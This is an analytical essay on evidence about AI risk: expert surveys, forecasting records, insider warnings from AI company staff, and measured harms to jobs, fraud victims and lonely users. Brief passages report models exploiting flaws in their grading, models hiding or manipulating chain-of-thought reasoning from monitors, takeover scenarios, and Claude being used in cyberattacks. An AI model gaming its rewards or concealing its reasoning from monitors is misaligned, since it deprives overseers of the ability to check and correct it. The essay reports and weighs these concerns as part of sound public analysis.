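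A better explanation may be that people rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. Somebody who has spent years on AI-designed weapons probably took up the subject because it seemed dangerous. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks also wouldn't show that a catastrophe is nearly certain, because one disaster could count under several headings. The order of the risks and the estimate of how much precautions would help are more useful than the percentages.

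Experts in the study also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and others affected by AI, such as employees subject to its decisions, scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk. The experts gave these groups at most moderate responsibility for preventing the harm, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers typically scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability, because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Companies that supply computing power and data scored lowest, at 2 on most risks.

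Airline passengers are in a similar position because they can die in a crash but cannot inspect the engines. In aviation, compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability give manufacturers strong reasons to protect others. Saeri and colleagues think such mechanisms for AI are either new or missing.

This gives some support to the complaint that companies are gambling with other people's lives. But who ought to be responsible is partly a moral question, and AI specialists have no special authority on moral questions. Developers would also share the harm in the very worst outcomes, since they would not survive human extinction either.

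### Why 3% and 51% can both be right

Two older surveys seem to give contradictory results about extinction. In the University College London survey, 3,718 researchers wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

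The surveys asked different questions, so the same views can put a researcher in different groups. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and be almost certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos. If asked for her biggest worry, she may well name the videos, which would put her among the 97% in the London survey. She would also belong to the worried group in the AI Impacts survey, which asked for a probability of extinction, because she would answer 10%.

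Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave probabilities and also said how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked only seventh by the share choosing "extreme" concern, although the median chance given for an extinction-like outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Similarly, the Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe, but only 21.6% included them in their top three concerns.

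The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of the sorting by hand, after automatic sorting worked badly. Alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) were separate categories. Adding these to the 3% for existential risk gives about 10%, close to the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest category. That 10% is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into several categories and some answers about advanced AI expressed no fear.

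O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Their survey shows that extinction is far from the front of most researchers' minds, which readers of the headlines would not expect. But it can't show how likely the 97% who didn't mention extinction think it is, because they weren't asked. The AI Impacts figures, likewise, do not show that half the field lives in fear.

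Researchers' opinions could have moved in either direction since the two surveys. AI Impacts found that between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, even though their forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of its extinction question. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. Mentioning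 loss of control probably gave researchers a specific scenario to imagine, and a specific scenario can feel more likely than a vague one.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a gap of about 70 years makes little sense. On the task question, people asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put it about 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it about 34 years away.

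Estimates of small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how a question is presented. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI, some of them after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Those who saw the examples gave answers almost a million times lower. Researchers who say "5%" may therefore just mean "very unlikely". Grace, defending her survey in *FAQ*, replies that someone who really meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Her reply is reasonable, though people may also think more about a danger because it already frightens them.

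Wording also caused a problem in the LEAP survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was sure that about a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" and most would choose something else could answer 23% while giving rapid progress almost no chance. The blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report.

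This also limits how the panel's forecasts of catastrophe can be used. An overall figure for 2100 would require weighting the 2% for slow progress, the 10% for rapid progress, and the forecasts for anything in between by the likelihood of each scenario. The original question about scenarios does not provide those likelihoods.

### Who answers the surveys

A survey can also mislead if the people who answer differ from those who don't. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues and heard from 15%. The London team wrote to 99,516 authors and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace puts the rate at 4%, counting only the 4,260 people (4.3%) left in the final analysis. In the Delphi study, 20% of the 826 experts whom the team could track completed the survey, and other participants had volunteered.

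Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote concern about existential risk.

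Grace's best evidence against serious bias is that researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Her invitation did not mention risk, respondents were paid, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. A small group of campaigners is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. However, the views of the 85% who did not respond remain unknown, and Dietterich's refusal shows that at least some sceptics chose not to take part.

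Estimates depend much more on which group is surveyed than on the response rate. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Few people would work in these fields unless they already thought the danger considerable.

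| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
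| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The outcomes differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Disempowerment is broader than extinction, and Grace admits that many researchers may not have been thinking of literal extinction. Still, the gap can be just as wide when groups answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

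### How earlier forecasts turned out

One way to choose between these groups is to compare how accurate their forecasts were in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

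Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

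Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results give no clear reason to trust the more worried experts over the other group. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that whatever had been happening would continue. Medians of many forecasts did not beat that rule either, but they were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a good reason to prefer a panel's answer to any one person's.

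Participants' accuracy on the three-year questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the coming century would be. Their short-term records therefore give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk or the specialists' 3%.

The record is indirect evidence about the danger, because it concerns the speed of AI progress. LEAP's experts think a catastrophe is about five times as likely if progress is rapid. Anyone who agrees, and who in 2022 expected slow progress, now has a reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

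More recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too cautious. The researchers who answered AI Impacts in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

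In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. A new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before that round of the survey closed.

Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress, though. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had expected.

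### What these probabilities can support

Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis", and he is surely right. An engineer who puts the chance of a part failing at 5% can usually point to tests on many similar parts, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to base an estimate on. The 5% in the AI Impacts survey measures opinion, and the same researchers might have said 10% if they had been asked a slightly different question.

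Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates, but argues that they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. The evidence for this is strong, because the assumption would be false even if the median of 5% were several times too high. The surveys are equally strong evidence against the claim that experts agree disaster is coming, since 68% of the AI Impacts respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

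When the same experts estimate a risk in two scenarios, the comparison is probably more reliable than either percentage, because someone who exaggerates one is likely to exaggerate the other. LEAP's experts think rapid AI progress is more dangerous than slow progress, and the Delphi experts think precautions would reduce all 24 risks. Neither finding depends on whether the true chance of catastrophe is closer to 1% or 10%.

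The next large batch of the tournament's questions is due to be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

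## Warnings from people inside the AI companies

Most researchers who answer surveys have probably never worked on a frontier model. In September 2026, several people who do work on these models said publicly, under their own names, that their work might kill everyone.

### What they said

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years on pre-training research, mostly at OpenAI, and had joined Anthropic only in May, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes his central claim, that "the people building AI" sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. He added that executives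 who sound measured in the press privately tell colleagues they are afraid.

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to win the AI race. He argued that neither company's safety work could withstand the pressure of that race, though *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not call the work fake. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

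Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and attracted far less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and 6.1 million people saw the post, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Coxon's post has had about 171 million views. Within two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was preparing a bill to pause AI development.

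*I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), credits the replies for this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are.

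On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He took the resignation as a criticism of the whole industry for moving too fast, and said that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible company in it (Mint, *'World has to work together...'*). That is a generous reading of a thread in which Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. The two also differ on the remedy, since Amodei wants to slow down without halting the training of new models.

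OpenAI's chief scientist published his own warning, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), two days before Coxon resigned. Based on "internal results", he expects that AI could keep improving at its present speed until it largely drives its own development. He believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. He gives no probability of extinction.

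Two well-known researchers spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, pioneered training AI from human feedback. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

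These people are not all predicting the same thing. Coxon's date in the table below comes from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Hinton was answering a BBC question about Hubinger's figure, and *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes his answer. Amodei's estimate is an older one that *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) cites against him.

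| | What might happen | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI is "out of control" | End of 2027 | It "could" happen |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Amodei | AI has a catastrophic effect on civilisation | Not specified | 10–25% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | Within three years | "High risk" |

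Christiano could accept Hubinger's figure for extinction and still expect a disaster much sooner, because an AI takeover might leave people alive. Hinton later told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Sincere belief and true belief

The episode is strong evidence that many people at these companies are afraid. One man's report of what his colleagues say in private would be weak evidence by itself. But Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic and had strong reasons to keep quiet or contradict him, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called his account "broadly accurate". More than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed the July petition for help in pacing the technology.

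"The people building AI" is still too broad a description, since by Coxon's own account many at OpenAI did not share the fear. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon could testify to what is common thinking at the two companies, though presumably not universal, but that other parts of the thread were speculation outside his expertise.

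Neither the sincerity of these warnings nor the number of people who agree with them shows that the fear is correct. Colleagues who read the same documents and eat lunch together don't form their views independently, so five similar estimates may be little more evidence than one. Their agreement counts for more if it rests on something they have seen and outsiders haven't.

### What insiders are in a position to know

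According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. OpenAI's researchers can watch such a model improve for months before anyone outside can try it, so when Pachocki says that progress is not slowing, he is describing results that outsiders would take some time to discover.

Insiders also know the state of their companies' safety plans. OpenAI has monitored its models mainly by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. He would be among the first to hear of one, and his statement is more believable because it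 embarrasses his employer.

Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison is partly unfair, because Coxon's work on pre-training gave him a good view of how fast models' abilities were growing, and he needed no special expertise to report what his colleagues were saying.

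Delangue has a point about extinction itself. People inside AI companies can report a safety failure, but estimating how many people it could kill takes expertise in other fields. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields their scenarios depend on. Sharp, a technology commentator, notes that making a biological weapon is difficult in practice, that launching nuclear weapons almost always requires several people, and that most large banks keep offline backups of their records. AI researchers have no special knowledge of these subjects or of how governments would behave once something had visibly gone wrong.

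Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 50% chance of superintelligence within a decade, a 50% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 40% chance that this kills everyone. Multiplying the three gives 10%, about Hubinger's figure. Working at Anthropic helps someone estimate the first number and probably the second, but it helps much less with the third. If biologists and military planners persuaded this person that 4% was more realistic for the third, the total would fall to 1%, though they might also persuade them to raise it. Even if the total were 1%, the first two numbers would still imply a one in four chance of losing control of a superintelligent system, which few people would find reassuring.

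### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies profit from the fear, because a product that might destroy the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and that attracts investors. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, suggests treating the industry's warnings with caution for this reason. The timing of Coxon's resignation didn't ease the suspicion, since Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Its stock market debut in November set a record, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, so the talk of extinction apparently didn't deter many buyers.

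Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but a marketer would say that too. His departure is better evidence. According to paddo, he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether. Hubinger's admission would also be odd marketing, since companies don't usually promote a product by saying that it may kill their customers and that they have no plan to prevent this. Anthropic's official response was a conventional statement about the strength of its safeguards.

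Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. In August, Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had helped to turn Americans against data centres and asked him to be a more positive advocate for his industry, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*. Baker's complaint doesn't quite refute the theory that the warnings are marketing, because a warning might hurt the industry while helping whichever company looks most responsible. Anthropic has presented itself as that company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. The suspicion is therefore most reasonable about Amodei and least reasonable about Coxon, who quit, or Hinton, who left Google three years earlier.

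Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that an investigation by the news site Pirate Wires found a communications firm with clients in AI safety had been arranging interviews for Coxon. Asked on Fox News whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he had replied, "Not at all." If the investigation is right, that answer was misleading, which is a reason to be careful with his account of how the campaign came about. The answer has little bearing on his claims about the companies, which other people confirmed.

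### Whether they are a bid for favourable rules

A related charge is that frightened governments will write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, had said a few months earlier that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this and said Amodei had asked for transparency rules that would bind Anthropic too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

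Huang has his own interest, since a slowdown would probably reduce chip sales. Albergotti (2025), drawing on long experience of covering companies, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". But sincere people can still propose rules that suit them. It is easier for a company to recommend a slower pace when it is already ahead, and the details of Amodei's legislative plan matter more here than his sincerity. Coxon's temporary ban is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would have stopped the work that he and his colleagues were paid to do.

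Samrat X and Sharma think that the leaders of AI companies may be trying to deceive the public and that AI may also kill everyone. Both could be true, since people can profit from fear of a real danger.

### Who ends up working there

Self-selection is a more serious problem for the warnings than marketing, because it affects even honest people. Anthropic attracts employees who already think AI is dangerous. Coxon spent his early adult years among London's "rationalists", according to Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, and the rationalist movement was discussing extinction from AI years before ChatGPT appeared. So some of the people now reporting their alarm from inside the companies were probably alarmed before they joined.

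Coxon's comparison of his two employers supports this. Both companies build models of roughly similar power, so if seeing those models were enough to frighten people, employees at both should be about equally frightened. He found that they were not, which suggests that hiring and company culture explain a good part of the difference. Marks's observation that senior people worry more is ambiguous in the same way. They may worry more because they know more, or because the most worried people founded the company and promoted others like themselves.

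Selection can also work in the other direction. Someone who thinks the danger is intolerable will probably refuse to work at an AI company, or will leave, as Coxon did. Those who stay have a large financial stake in believing that things will turn out well. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Whose expertise counts

The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, objects to the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball argues that interviewers respond with amazement to industry figures, whether they promise paradise or doom, and label everyone else "sceptics". His example is Hinton, who suspects that present AI systems are conscious. Very few scientists who study consciousness agree, and Hinton's prize was for other work, but his fame still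 lends his opinion authority.

Ball and Bender are right about whose views get heard. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that reading about extinction doesn't make people care much less about present harms, but they didn't test which experts journalists call or ministers invite. Ball and Bender's argument is a reason to consult more kinds of expert, since a cognitive scientist can't say what OpenAI's unreleased model does and Pachocki can't say how an epidemic spreads. It doesn't show how great the danger is.

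Marcus, an outside expert, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, and he tells readers not to worry about human extinction by 2030. But Talking Points Memo also quotes him calling the thread a "disconcerting (and plausible)" first-hand account of dangerous thinking at two leading companies.

The companies could make such judgements easier. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, agrees with Pachocki about the danger. But Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI* reports that he told the BBC OpenAI's warnings risk looking like self-interested hype unless the company says more about its specific reasons for caution. OpenAI could start by saying more about Pachocki's "internal results".

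## Harms recorded so far

The insiders' warnings mostly concern AI that nobody has built yet, but AI already in use has also done harm, and researchers have begun to measure how much. This requires working out what would have happened without AI. To study a chatbot, researchers can randomly assign people to use it or give it up and compare the groups. Nobody can do that with a labour market or an election, so many of the best-known figures show only that AI and a harm appeared together.

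### Jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by "exposure", meaning how far a language model could do or speed up the work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones.

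Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, young people's employment has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there are now 89 in the first and 110 in the second, so the first group has 19% fewer. About half of this gap is growth that didn't happen, not lost jobs. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6%.

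There are good reasons to suspect AI. The declines appear mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has kept widening, long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the economists exclude technology firms. But the occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point. The gap also shrinks when the economists allow for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

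Some European figures look similar. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell 14%, from about 279,000 in the third quarter of 2022 to 239,000, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. For France, *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (Bertheau, 2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed.

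Other studies find no effect. In Canadian survey data up to August 2026, the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs that AI could most easily replace (HeadTopics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Eurofound, a European Union agency, found that across 27 countries, hiring in the occupations that use AI most had slowed about equally for young people and for those aged 30 to 49. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or other groups of workers.

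Some of these findings are compatible. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed, so a shortage of programming jobs may not raise unemployment. National surveys also include few young people in any one occupation, so sampling noise could hide a real effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar, one of the three economists behind the payroll study, had found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the main American household survey. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the theory that AI is the main cause, since youth hiring fell most where AI matters least. AI is probably one of several things holding back young people's hiring, at least in some occupations, but nobody has yet isolated its share.

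The clearest early effects were on freelancers, whose clients can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

Employers' own explanations for layoffs are much weaker evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted about 1.2 million by American employers in 2025, of which employers attributed about 55,000 to AI. A company that has lost customers may blame AI because investors would rather hear about efficiency than weak demand. Another may leave AI out of its explanation to avoid bad publicity.

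Workers' explanations have the same weakness. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion. Three per cent of all American workers would be roughly five million people, several times the total job cuts that employers announced in 2025. So either many small losses go unannounced or some people wrongly blame AI. A survey about lost jobs also misses the people in the payroll study, who were never hired.

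### Fraud and cybercrime

Americans reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before. PPC Land reports that 22,364 of about a million complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, or roughly 4% of all reported losses. Even if the entire $893 million had been new in 2025, it would account for only about a fifth of the year's increase. The FBI had never published a separate figure for AI before, so the change from earlier years is unknown.

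Online fraud was an enormous business without AI. Cryptocurrency investment scams took $7.2 billion in 2025. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) quotes the FBI attributing these scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force human trafficking victims to carry them out. People over 60 lost the most of any age group, nearly $7.75 billion across all types of crime.

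SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". This is plausible because a victim who believed a cloned voice or a well-written email may never learn that AI produced it. CyberScoop points out that many victims also report nothing, but this lowers both the total and the AI figure, so it is weak evidence about AI's share.

The figure could also be too high. A victim may wrongly suspect AI, or the fraudster may have promised huge returns from an "AI trading system" that never existed. And when a criminal clones a daughter's voice to get money from her parents, he might have got it anyway with a text message. The $893 million is the total lost in cases where somebody mentioned AI, which could be more or less than the losses that AI added. To find out which, investigators would have to closely examine a random sample of fraud cases, including those where the victim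 did not suspect AI.

There are well-documented cases of hacking with AI, but no comparable total. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. The report shows that AI can carry out most of a real attack, but it covers only a campaign that the company noticed on its own service.

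### Chatbots as companions

A third of young people have used AI as a companion or friend, according to a 2026 study by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The researchers surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that far more had asked AI for information (82%) or advice (68%).

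Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness than non-users, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. That is a smaller difference than a 70% higher chance. For example, if 25 in 100 non-users were severely lonely, about 36 in 100 companion users would be.

Gallup's researchers say their survey can't show why chatbot use and loneliness are linked. Chatbots may make young people lonely by taking time they would have spent with friends, or lonely young people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. Something else, such as a recent move or trouble at home, may lead to both. The samples are also weaker than their size suggests. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that Gallup chose participants at random only in Kenya and South Africa.

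*Young adults who use AI for mental health* (PhillyVoice, 2026) describes a study with the same difficulty. Americans aged 18 to 24 who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health were more likely to have significant depression or anxiety, which is unsurprising because people with these conditions have more reason to seek help. The chatbot users were also more likely to reach out to friends or family.

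*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question, they found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they instead found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Both could be happening, but the findings are not yet firm because they changed with the measure used.

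*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. However, the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so they can't establish which came first.

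Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who does what. In a study of 296 first-semester students, some texted a fellow student every day for two weeks, some talked to a supportive chatbot and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot did no better than the journal, but it didn't make the students lonelier.

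Making a chatbot warmer or more personal also seems to matter little over about a month. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by voice or text, with different kinds of conversation, for four weeks and found that these differences had no significant effect on loneliness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users briefly improved their mood but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. Everyone in these two experiments used a chatbot, so neither can show what would happen if people stopped using one.

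Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random, and blocked more than 30 such services on their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. The effect on loneliness was small, a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. It was still present two weeks after the ban ended, among the 442 people who answered again.

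Only a small part of the participants' use was social. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and some said that without AI they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. So the best causal evidence that AI makes people lonelier comes from general ChatGPT users rather than teenagers with AI friends, and it concerns ordinary assistants, which few people worry about. Even this evidence is open to doubt, because participants knew which group they were in when they rated their own loneliness. Those who used AI for more hours a day also gained no more from stopping, which is odd if longer use causes more loneliness.

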